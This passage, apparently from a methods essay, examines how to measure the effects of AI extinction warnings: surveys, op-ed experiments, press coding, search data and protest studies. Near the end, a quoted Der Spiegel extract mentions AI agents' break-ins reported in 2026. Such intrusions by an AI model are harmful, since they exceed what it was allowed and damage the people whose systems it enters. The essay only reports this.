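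The study had no control group, and its two authors were the speaker and the moderator. They acknowledged that people who had just heard the talk might have felt social pressure to give a higher estimate. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they disliked what they heard. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. It would have been smaller still if some had lowered theirs.

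### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Timnit Gebru complained that the pause letter promoted a science-fiction scenario at the expense of present problems. An experiment can partly test for this kind of harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruited through Prolific in February, May and June 2024. Half of the May sample was British, and all the other participants were American.

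Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either threats to human existence, immediate harms, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

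The headlines about extinction made people take catastrophic risks somewhat more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophes by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, about the same average change as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had stayed put. On a ten-point version of the question, the effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will appear significant by chance.

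Reading about extinction mostly did not reduce concern about present harms. In February, people who had read about extinction rated AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm than the control group did. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction. The June experiment, with 4,800 people, did not repeat this drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. Hoes and Gilardi reported no consistent evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, called the claim of distraction simply untrue.

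The experiments are good evidence about what readers worry about a few minutes after seeing some headlines. They don't show whether extinction warnings direct money and political attention to the wrong problems, which critics also fear. Although a reader can worry about two dangers at once, a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. No one in the experiments read a proposal as extreme as Yudkowsky's, so the results also don't show whether blunter demands would have reduced other concerns.

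### Asking people to choose between messages

Campaigners often test messages by asking people which they prefer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues did this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

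The researchers concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their test shows only that people prefer other themes. A message that ranks last out of 18 can still win support. The test could not show whether this one did, because it had no control group and did not ask about people's views. The Existential Risk Observatory found higher support for a pause after people had read about extinction, and both findings could be right.

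Respondents may also be poor judges of what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as political, and often considered retraining their own responsibility, so the winning theme might produce few letters to Congress. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded line makes a large difference to its score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average.

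They argued that extinction did poorly because reminders of death make people defensive, so most of the public would dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But readers' concern rose in the experiments with extinction articles and headlines. If the defensive reaction were strong and immediate, concern should have fallen or stayed flat. People may still push the thought away later, which a survey taken minutes after reading would miss.

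### Answers that please the researcher

In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article. But people who are asked how much their concern has grown can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and may give it. Pollsters try to avoid this demand effect with neutral wording, but it is harder to avoid when the researcher has just given people an article with an obvious message.

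People who read an article in an experiment may give the answers they think the researcher wants. A control group doesn't remove this bias, because people who haven't read the article don't know what those answers are. The bias therefore shows up as a difference between the groups. Researchers can reduce it by asking again days later, in a survey that doesn't mention the article, or by recording what people do, such as whether they join a mailing list.

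The best evidence that op-eds change people's opinions, and not just the answers they give to be polite, comes from outside AI. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five real op-eds or none. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on Amtrak, climate change, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. The main experiment had 3,571 participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Readers moved towards the op-ed author's position by the equivalent of 10 to 20 percentage points.

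The researchers questioned the participants again after 10 and 30 days without showing them the op-eds again. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it hardly shrank further by day 30. The op-eds had almost no effect on answers about the other topics. Coppock and colleagues argued that a change made only to please the researchers would not have lasted a month. Some participants might have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, so the researchers gave half of those they recontacted an unrelated task to distract them.

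They repeated the experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the average effect as 0.28 standard deviations in this group and 0.52 in the main experiment, so the professionals moved about half as far. In the main experiment, Democrats moved less than Republicans, as one would expect with libertarian articles, but on average they also moved towards the author's view. This counts against the idea that a one-sided article usually drives its opponents further away. But a flat tax is a familiar proposal, and none of the writers asked readers to accept a risk of nuclear war.

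### Forgetting, replies and unwilling readers

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* lists three possible reasons why experimental effects fade: participants no longer feel pressure to please the researcher, they have forgotten the information, or they have met opposing arguments. The reason matters to a campaigner. If the part of the effect that faded was only politeness, those readers had never changed their minds. If they forgot, a second article might persuade them again. If critics talked them out of it, the same critics would probably respond to a second article.

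Critics can also reach readers first, and their criticism may act as an advance warning. Many people must have heard of the TIME op-ed through a scornful post or a headline about airstrikes before reading any of it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings about political persuasion by AI reduced the change in attitudes and beliefs by 48%. That figure may not carry over to an op-ed about AI. A researcher could test the effect of early criticism directly by showing some participants a critical post before the op-ed and others the op-ed alone.

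People in an experiment also differ from those who would choose to read an article. Participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's study read what the researchers gave them, and some would have scrolled past it at home. TIME's readers chose to open the op-ed, and some already agreed with it, so it could do little to change their views. The Harvard audience had chosen to come, so its answers are a better guide to how a talk affects people who attend talks than to how it would affect everyone else. To approximate an article's actual readership, researchers can ask participants which of several articles they would pick, assign the articles at random anyway, and then analyze separately those who would have picked the op-ed. They can also arrange for news outlets to publish stories at randomly chosen times, so that people come across them as they normally would.

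### From the readers to the whole country

An effect on readers has to shrink a great deal before it becomes an effect on a country. Suppose an op-ed raises support for a pause by 6 percentage points among people who read it, 5% of adults read it, and half of the effect lasts. National support then rises by

6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15 percentage points

That is about 400,000 American adults. A pollster comparing polls from before and after the op-ed would need about 1.7 million respondents in each to detect the effect reliably. If the op-ed moved its readers by 15 points, roughly what the studies of real articles found, the lasting national effect would be about 0.4 points, and each poll would still need about 280,000 respondents.

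The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar calculation about its own work. In 2021 it placed articles in two Dutch newspapers with a claimed combined readership of about 1.2 million. It assumed that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last, which implies 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion. But not every newspaper reader reads every article. If one in ten read these two, the estimate falls to between 9,000 and 12,000, and it still doesn't account for the difference between a study volunteer and someone skimming a newspaper.

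Op-eds can still be a cheap way to change minds. Coppock and colleagues estimated that an op-ed costs between about 50 cents and $3 per mind changed, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Even if the true readership were a tenth of what they assumed, the cost would be $5 to $30, which many campaigns would pay. The estimate counts only readers who move toward the author's view.

People who never read a blunt article may matter more than those who do. Suppose that 5% of adults read the article and support among them rises by 6 points, while another 30% see only a mocking headline and support among them falls by 1 point. Each change moves national support by 0.3 points, so the two cancel out. A study with 50 or even 1,000 people per group would not detect a 1-point fall. Whether the article raises or lowers national support could therefore depend on a reaction too small for most experiments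 to detect, among people most of them do not include.

### Measuring trust as well as support

Critics of the TIME op-ed said it would make Yudkowsky and his allies lose their credibility. None of the studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, Kestin and Soares, or Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people trusted such speakers less afterwards. The Observatory asked about trust in news outlets, not in speakers. A reader might finish the op-ed more afraid of AI but also convinced that its author is a fanatic, and a question about support for a pause would measure only the effect of the fear.

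A researcher could measure both by randomly assigning people to read the op-ed as published, the op-ed without its sentence about airstrikes, or an article on another subject. The unrelated article is a placebo, included so that every group does the same amount of reading. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised stories make distant policy risks feel closer, used an interactive placebo for the same purpose. It aimed for 300 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. With 50 per group, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.56 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of an op-ed in the main experiment by Coppock and colleagues.

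Ten days later, in what looks like a separate survey, she would ask about support for a pause, trust in Yudkowsky, and trust in someone like Yoshua Bengio, who gives a similar warning in milder terms. The answers about Bengio would show whether one speaker's bluntness reduces trust in another. A fourth group could see only a headline about the op-ed. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points between any two groups, she would need about 1,600 people in each to complete the second survey. She could also run the study before the op-ed is published, while the author can still cut the sentence.

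## What press coverage can show

Many people who hear about a blunt op-ed do so through headlines, columns and jokes, so its effect on a country depends partly on what journalists write about it. Coverage is also easier than opinion to study afterwards, because newspapers keep dated archives that an evaluator can search years later. A pollster cannot go back and ask what people thought in February 2023 about an AI pause. To measure coverage, the evaluator has to choose outlets, search terms and a way of classifying the results, and each choice can create an apparent change or hide a real one.

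### Choosing outlets and search terms

Which outlets to study depends on whose reading matters. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wanted the news that most people see. They started with the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. That left 18 sites, such as the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses only the Wall Street Journal, which makes sense for a study of investors. Someone who wants to know what Senate staff read about the TIME op-ed would need the subscription papers that the first study left out.

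The mix of outlets can also change during a study. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the Ryazanov collection came from the six months before ChatGPT's release. If an outlet with an unusual view of AI starts to cover the subject, the average tone of coverage changes even if each existing outlet's tone stays the same. An evaluator can avoid mistaking this for a change in outlets' views by comparing each outlet's coverage with its own earlier coverage.

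Search terms can also miss relevant articles and catch irrelevant ones. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the newspaper database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found more than 2,000 English-language items since 2005. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. Her terms would miss a report that only quoted the extinction statement, because its wording is "risk of extinction". They would catch an article that called AI an existential risk to newspapers' advertising income. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) had several people choose search terms with the help of software, because earlier research had shown that one person working alone almost always chooses an inadequate set.

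The raw results then need cleaning. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles and discarded 4,827 as duplicates or near-duplicates, 4,525 that did not mention AI in the body text, and 132 that were not in English. Whether to discard duplicates depends on the research question, because a news agency story that appears in 40 newspapers reflects one reporter's judgement but reaches the readers of all 40.

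An evaluator also has to decide whether to report the number of articles or their share of the total, because both can be accurate and still support different conclusions. In the same collection, the average number of articles a month rose from 132 before ChatGPT to 842 afterwards. The share with at least some language about danger rose only from 37.7% to 44.8%, but because total coverage grew so much, the number of these articles rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377.

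Counting the articles that mention an episode usually overstates how much coverage it added. Suppose 300 articles mention an open letter in its first week, while the total number of articles about AI risk rises from 200 a week to 350. If nothing else changed, the letter added 150 articles. The other 150 that mention it would have appeared anyway, about something else or with other people quoted.

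### Negative about AI, or about the people who warn

Many studies score each article by how positive or negative its language is. An invented headline about Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, "Doom prophet's plan to bomb data centres is pure madness", criticises Yudkowsky, not AI. A program that counts negative words would still score it as strongly negative, and an evaluator might mistake that score for a sign of growing alarm about AI.

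Suppose an evaluator collects 100 articles about AI risk from before an op-ed and 100 from after it, and that no article criticises both AI and the people who warn about it.

| Articles out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about AI | 45 | 40 |
| Negative about people who warn of AI | 5 | 20 |
| Negative in total | 50 | 60 |

Press criticism of AI fell slightly after the op-ed, while criticism of the people who warn about AI quadrupled. The total combines the two, so a reader who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that the op-ed had made the press more worried. A single tone score would likewise count the damage that Yudkowsky's critics feared as a success.

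Coders need to rate separately how dangerous each article makes AI look and how credible it makes the people who warn about AI look. The same article often affects both. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes how AI could contribute to a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It also quotes a security researcher on one of OpenAI's advisory councils, who thinks such arguments are science fiction and appeal to a "childish style of thinking". A coder should record that the mockery comes from someone the reporter interviewed, since a reporter seeking balance will quote a critic whatever she thinks of the warning.

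Standard ways of classifying articles by *frame*, the angle from which they present a subject, do not cover how articles portray the person giving a warning. University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes a scheme by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues that distinguishes stories about existential risk, stories about immediate harms such as deepfakes, and the argument that AI should advance quickly because its benefits outweigh minimal risks. These categories describe views of AI, so an evaluator would have to add her own for views of the messenger and apply them to each named speaker separately. If articles about Yoshua Bengio became more dismissive after the TIME op-ed, that would be some evidence that one speaker's bluntness had hurt another.

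She would also need to know how common ridicule was before the op-ed. Nerlich notes that when Cambridge academics set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". Similar jokes in April 2023 therefore don't by themselves show that the op-ed caused them.

Even a careful count of ridicule measures only how journalists treated a speaker, and readers do not always share a columnist's contempt.

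### Checking the coders

People disagree about tone, so researchers have at least two coders judge the same texts independently. Ryazanov and colleagues did this with 400 sentences that contained language about danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The coders decided whether each sentence presented AI as a source of danger, a protection against it, or neither, and agreed more than 75% of the time.

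That figure flatters them, because coders would often agree by luck. In the later sentences, one coder called AI a source of danger in 64% of cases and the other in 67.5%. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on whether a sentence belonged in that category in

0.64 × 0.675 + 0.36 × 0.325 ≈ 55%

of cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. With 75% agreement it would be (0.75 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that moderate. In this study it does little harm, since both coders found a similar rise: from 35% to 64% for one, and from 31% to 67.5% for the other.

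Coders' expectations can also affect how they read an article. A coder who knows that an article appeared the day after the TIME op-ed may read scorn into it, so an evaluator should remove the dates and shuffle the articles before coding begins.

A computer model can classify thousands of articles, but its mistakes matter most when the target is rare. Suppose 5% of articles ridicule people who warn about AI, and a model correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 9.25% of all articles, and more than half of those will be false alarms. If real ridicule then doubles to 10%, the model will flag 13.5%, so the doubling will look like a rise of about 46%. An evaluator can estimate both error rates and correct for them by hand-coding random samples of articles from before and after the warning. She needs both samples because coverage of the warning can bring new vocabulary,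 such as "airstrike", that the model handles badly.

### What the counts found

Ryazanov and colleagues have the most detailed figures for spring 2023. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence described, and the share of labels for warnings tripled after ChatGPT's release. Part of the growth in language about danger came from specific abuses, such as fraud with AI-written emails, and part came from vague references to the dangers of AI. The vague references' share of the danger sentences roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count. Any effect of the extinction warnings should appear mainly in this vague group, though the group would include much else.

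The study cannot show what effect the pause letter had. It compares the six months before 30 November 2022 with the six months after, so GPT-4, the pause letter, the TIME op-ed and Hinton's departure all fall in the later period. The collection stops a day after the extinction statement. The software also labels warnings the same way whether or not the writer respected the person who gave them. The articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. The paper's abstract gives tenfold growth, but its monthly averages imply a little over sixfold.

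*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, used a stricter test, classifying articles by whether their core argument was about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. The number of articles grew sharply from January 2023. Those about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks, including extinction, increased more modestly, but most articles made no core argument about risk. This suggests that many of the 44.8% of English-language articles that mentioned some danger were not mainly about risk.

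Accounts differ on how the press treated the extinction statement, and no count settles the question. On the day it was released, CNN (2023) complained that news organizations were treating it as just another headline. Two weeks later, Nerlich wrote that AI as an existential risk had become a major talking point by the end of May. Both could be right if many articles ran but few made the front page. To find out, an evaluator would have to record where each story ran and how long it was.

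The wording of later articles sometimes shows where a writer got an idea. An article that puts AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war" has probably borrowed from the extinction statement. A comparison with nuclear weapons alone is much weaker evidence. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes this comparison as common in all three newspapers its researchers studied, and Elon Musk had already tweeted in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

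Research on more recent coverage is thin. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (August 2026) describes large-scale research on public discussion about AI as a still relatively small field, and the Wall Street Journal collection ends in December 2025. There seems to be plenty of commentary on the coverage of the September 2026 warnings, but no published count of that coverage so far. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage gave readers too few answers. Kommersant's *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*, a Russian round-up of the world's press from 14 September, found that commentators accepted that there was a danger, while some accused business leaders of stoking fear for selfish reasons.

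If that impression is right, the press had come to take the danger seriously without trusting everyone who warned of it, and a single tone score would have missed the difference. But an editor picked the extracts, so we can't tell from them how common either view was. In one extract, a writer in Der Spiegel explained why he now found the warnings credible. He said that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed them as publicity through fear, but that the agents' break-ins and the independent reports on them had changed the situation.

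### What searches measure

Google Trends, a free service that shows how often people search for a term, is a quick way to check whether the public noticed something. Ryazanov and colleagues used it to show that searches for "ChatGPT" and "AI" surged immediately after ChatGPT's release. According to Columbia Journalism Review, online news coverage did not pick up much until January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, so heavy press coverage cannot explain the first surge of interest.

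Search data show what people looked for, but not why. Most people who type "ChatGPT" probably want to use it. Searches for Yudkowsky's name after the TIME op-ed could have come from new supporters, people who had just read a joke about him, or journalists. The data also miss people who read the whole article, agreed with it, and had no need to search.

The scale of a Google Trends chart can also mislead. Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and shows everything else in proportion, without giving the number of searches. If searches for "AI extinction" were one five-hundredth of the peak for "ChatGPT", they would appear as 0.2 on a shared chart, and the line would look flat even if they tripled. On its own chart, the same term would reach 100 even if only a few thousand people had searched for it.

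### An experiment with real news

All these counts are hard to interpret because editors choose what to publish and when. They run more stories about AI when readers are already interested, so a rise in public discussion after a burst of coverage may have the same cause as the coverage. King and colleagues avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to choose the publication date by coin toss.

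Over nearly five years, the researchers recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and each prepared an article. The researchers ruled out breaking news. They picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar events, and tossed a coin to decide in which week the outlets would publish and promote the articles, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets carried on as normal. Because anyone in the country might read or hear about the articles, the researchers treated the whole nation in a given week as a single unit. They ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

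In publication weeks the outlets ran an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area, compared with 7.72 in other weeks. Those roughly three extra articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day. Over six days they led to 13,166 additional posts, or about 4,500 per extra article. The total equals 62.7% of an ordinary day's posts, or 10.4% of an ordinary week's. The effect was gone by about the sixth day. It was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and part of the increase came from more people posting.

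The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. This result is less certain, because the researchers had planned the study to detect changes in the amount of discussion, and the shift became statistically significant only when they combined five or six days. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed may have posted more than people who disagreed.

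The experiment is the best evidence that a few articles can prompt discussion across a country. But it tested ordinary journalism in quiet weeks, and many of the outlets were small progressive publications such as The Nation and Truthout. It therefore doesn't show what effect a call for airstrikes in TIME would have.

### How a campaign could copy it

A campaign group could run a smaller version of the study with articles that do not depend on the news, such as interviews with local researchers or reports on what AI companies plan to build nearby. It would prepare the articles in advance, agree with editors on pairs of weeks, and toss a coin to choose which week in each pair they run. It could then compare new members, searches and calls to politicians' offices between weeks with and without the articles. Editors would have to know about the experiment and be free to refuse, as they were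 in the original study.

The group would need many pairs. With one pair, the publication week would be busier half the time even if the article did nothing. Five is the smallest number of pairs that could meet the customary one-in-twenty standard, because all five publication weeks would be busier by chance only once in 32 tries. Real effects are too uneven to show up in every pair, which is why King and colleagues needed 35. At one pair a fortnight, 35 pairs take about 16 months.

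Holding back some regions is faster. Suppose the group has local op-eds ready for 40 cities, and publishes in a random 20 in March and the other 20 in June. In April it can compare how many new members each set of cities gained. If the standard deviation between cities is typically about 10 new members a month, the group could reliably detect an effect of about 9 extra members per city. If it first paired similar cities and randomly chose which of each pair went first, and that cut the standard deviation to 6, it could detect an effect of about 5. Readers in the June cities might see the March articles online, making the effect look smaller than it was, so articles on strongly local subjects would work best.

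The same method could address the dispute about bluntness directly. The group could send a blunt version of the article to a random half of the cities and a milder version to the rest, instead of delaying half the articles. It would learn how the two versions compare, but not whether either is better than publishing nothing.

None of this is possible with a single national op-ed. TIME could not have published Yudkowsky's article in only half the country. It could have tossed a coin to choose the publication date, but that would give one week with the article and one without, and a single pair proves almost nothing. The weeks after publication would not be a fair comparison either, because people went on arguing about the article long after it appeared. Yudkowsky was also responding to the pause letter, and an author who wants to join a current debate will rarely agree to let a coin toss decide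 the date. For an article like that, an evaluator has to fall back on placebo dates and comparisons with other countries, despite their weaknesses.

### Whether coverage is a benefit

A sceptic can object that press coverage doesn't measure anything a campaign wants. Coverage does not slow down an AI company, and if Amodei is right about 2023, prominent coverage helped cause the backlash. A campaign that judges itself by the amount of coverage it gets will also learn to say whatever the press will report.

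People who treat press coverage as a sign of success usually argue that it is a step towards policy. King and colleagues argue that governments can ignore one person's opinion but respond to opinions that many people express in public, and they found in an experiment that articles increase such expression. Showing that this public discussion leads to a hearing or a law takes separate evidence, and that outcome may depend on a few articles that the right officials read. Government decisions can also produce coverage. For example, the last British headline in Nerlich's collection was about the United States joining Rishi Sunak's planned summit on AI risk.

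If press coverage is valuable only because it leads to other results, an evaluator should not count both the coverage and those results. For example, if a letter produced 150 extra articles that led to one hearing, the evaluator should count the hearing, and count the articles only for any other effects they had, such as bringing in members or making a speaker look foolish.

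## Recruitment, donations and the effects of protest

Joining a campaign takes more effort than answering a poll, so new members are better evidence that a warning mobilized people than a favourable poll result is. Campaign groups already collect much of this evidence through dated sign-ups on their websites, donation records and, usually, head counts at protests. But these records do not show who would have joined anyway, and they leave out people who read the warning and decided to stay away.

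### Counting the people who join

Suppose a group normally gains 20 members a day. Its founder publishes an op-ed, and over the next seven days it gains 300, 180, 100, 60, 40, 30 and 20. The week's total is 730, but an ordinary week would have brought 140, so the excess is 590. Some of those 590 people may have joined later anyway. If sign-ups then drop to 16 a day for the next 60 days, about 240 of them probably would have, and the net gain is 350. An evaluator who looked only at the first week would overstate the gain by about two-thirds. She should also check how many of the new members are still active six months later.

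The pause letter's signatures can also be counted by date, but signing took only a minute. To learn whether the letter mobilized anyone, an evaluator would have to check how many signatories later gave money, changed jobs or came to a protest. No published study seems to have done this.

Many websites give all the credit for a new member to the last link that person clicked before joining. This *last-touch* credit can be misleading. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023, two months after the pause letter, so last-touch credit might go to the letter, the TIME op-ed or GPT-4. Yet he first became worried about AI when he read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Crediting only the book would also be misleading, because he did not found a protest group until 2023. A sign-up form can at least separate the two influences by asking what first made someone worry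 and what made them join that day.

A few large gifts can outweigh all other donations. If 500 people give $40 each after an op-ed and one person gives $200,000, the total is $220,000, but almost all of it came from one person. The number of donors is a better measure than the total of how widely the op-ed moved people. A donor may also give PauseAI money that she would otherwise have given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. PauseAI's income would then rise, but the movement as a whole would gain nothing. An evaluator needs the accounts of several groups to notice this.

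Job applications to AI safety organisations also rise when those organisations advertise more posts or when technology companies lay people off, so a rise after a warning may have another cause. Comparing applications for one unchanged post before and after the warning is fairer. That comparison still leaves out a student who reads an op-ed, changes her degree and applies four years later.

Even attendance can be hard to establish. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the first nationwide rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, on 15 April 2009. They had attendance figures from the movement itself, the New York Times and a think tank. They got a national total of about 440,000 protesters by averaging the three figures for each county, and about 810,000 by taking the highest. Small protests are easier to count. PauseAI's first,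 in Brussels in May 2023, drew five people, according to a headline at the time.

### Asking newcomers what brought them

Groups that want to know why people joined usually ask them. Surveys of people who work on AI safety also ask what influenced them, listing options such as books, courses, friends and news articles. The answers show which influences are common, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened without any one of them. People also remember famous influences better than minor ones. If 30% of new members name the TIME op-ed, the group might still have gained most of those people without it, because someone who was ready to worry about AI in April 2023 could have read plenty of other material on the subject.

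These surveys also reach only people who joined, so they miss those who found the op-ed absurd and stopped reading. A group can count cancelled memberships, unsubscriptions and declined invitations, but those come from people who had already shown some interest. To find the others, an evaluator would have to list likely recruits before the episode, such as everyone who had taken an introductory course on AI safety, and contact the whole list afterwards. She might find that 4% had joined a group because of the op-ed and 10% had lost interest because of it, which membership records would not show. Both figures would still depend on people's own explanations.

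### Why rain can stand in for a coin toss

Large rallies tend to take place where a movement is already strong. Such places would probably produce more volunteers and votes even if nobody held a rally, so a simple comparison of places with large and small rallies exaggerates what rallies do. Madestam and colleagues used the weather to get around this, in five steps:

1. Rain keeps people at home. Of the 2,758 counties in the study, 588 had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day. Rain cut the share of a county's population that protested by 0.082 percentage points, about half of the average turnout of 0.16%.
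2. Whether it rains on one particular day is close to random, once one allows for the fact that some places are wetter than others. The researchers therefore compared counties where rain had been about equally likely, judging by weather records since 1980.
3. If the weather really was random, rainy and dry counties should have been alike beforehand. They were. Republicans had won 50.4% of the 2008 House vote in the rainy counties and 51.8% in the dry ones, a difference well within chance.
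4. Later differences between the two sets of counties, if they are larger than chance would explain, must then be due to the weather on the day of the rallies.
5. Dividing a later difference by the difference in turnout gives the effect of each additional protester.

Rain used this way is called an *instrument*, something that changes how much of a treatment people get but does not affect the outcome in any other way. The table shows what the researchers found, with the result of step 5 in the last column.

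| Outcome | Average | Extra where it stayed dry | Per additional protester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters, April 2009 | 0.16% of population | 0.082 points | – |
| Local organisers, July 2010 | 0.058% of population | 0.0077 points | 0.09 |
| Protesters, April 2010 | 0.070% of population | 0.065 points | 0.8 |
| Republican House votes, November 2010 | 15.0% of population | 1.04 points | 12.6 |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12.0% of respondents | 5.7 points | – |

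Donations to one Tea Party fundraising committee were also about 15% higher in the dry counties. As a check, the researchers repeated their analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of these placebo dates produced a combined effect as large as the actual protest date did.

The last column, unlike the others, assumes that rain affected later events only by reducing turnout. But rain may also have made the people who did come less enthusiastic, and it may have kept reporters away. Newspapers in rainy areas ran about one article fewer on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20–25%. The researchers thought this was because editors ignored small rallies, but if the rain itself kept reporters away, some of the 12.6 votes were due to press coverage and not to the additional protester. Even if the assumption is wrong, the comparison between dry and rainy counties is sound, and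 it shows that fine weather on one afternoon still made a difference 19 months later.

The same data offer a rare check on activists' accounts of how they joined. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed Tea Party activists, most of whom had first become involved around the time of these rallies. Dry counties had only about 13% more organisers, relative to the average. If every organiser had needed a rally to get started, halving turnout should have roughly halved their number, so many would probably have become involved some other way. But future organisers may have been keen enough to attend in the rain, in which case the 13% understates the rallies' effect on them.

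### Whether AI protests are large enough

The method needs many protests on the same day in places with different weather. PauseAI's protests of 13 May 2024 fit this design, but they took place in only thirteen countries. By comparison, the Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties, with an average of 815 people at each.

Suppose an AI protest draws 40 people in dry weather and 20 in the rain. At the Tea Party's rate of about nine organisers per hundred protesters, the movement would gain about two fewer organisers in each rainy city. If the number of new organisers typically varies by about 10 between cities for other reasons, an evaluator would need about 800 protests to detect that difference reliably, with rain at half of them. If it rained at only a fifth of them, the evaluator would need about 1,200.

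Thirteen protests would be too few for her to complete even the first step, estimating how rain affects turnout. If turnout typically varies by 30 people from city to city and it rained at three of the thirteen protests, the estimate would have a standard error of about 20 people, as large as the effect itself. Rain may also reduce turnout less at small protests than at large ones, because people who come to small protests tend to be committed. One very large march would not help either, because everyone there would have the same weather and she would have nothing to compare.

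A campaign can create the random variation itself by randomly choosing whom to invite personally. Suppose it phones a random half of its 5,000-person mailing list to invite them to a protest and sends the other half only the usual email. Of the people called, 7% attend, compared with 2% of the others. A year later, 7% of the people called are volunteers, compared with 5% of the others. Dividing the 2-point difference in volunteering by the 5-point difference in attendance gives 0.4 extra volunteers for each extra person who attended. A list of 5,000 is just large enough to detect such a difference. The call should only invite people, because a long, friendly conversation might lead someone to volunteer whether or not she went to the protest.

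This would measure a protest's effect on the people who take part, which may be most of the effect a small protest has. Skocpol and Williamson found that people who first met at a rally often went on to start a local Tea Party group together. Five protesters in Brussels are unlikely to change Belgian opinion, but they might still found a national organisation. The rate of 12.6 votes per protester should not be applied to them, because it comes from rallies of several hundred people in a country where a national movement was already forming.

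### Tactics that attract attention and repel people

The Tea Party study compares larger rallies with smaller ones. Campaigners disagree mostly about whether to hold peaceful rallies or blockades, which the study does not compare.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on "extreme" protest actions, defined as those that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. The participants, who numbered 3,399 according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia, expressed less support for movements that used such tactics, whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump or opposition to abortion. The researchers attributed this to a sequence in which observers thought the action immoral, then felt less emotional connection to the movement, and then identified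 with it less. The dilemma is that the same actions can win publicity and put pressure on institutions.

Activists may not notice when extreme tactics reduce public support. In an earlier working paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, self-described activists said they were willing to use such tactics because they thought these would win over the public.

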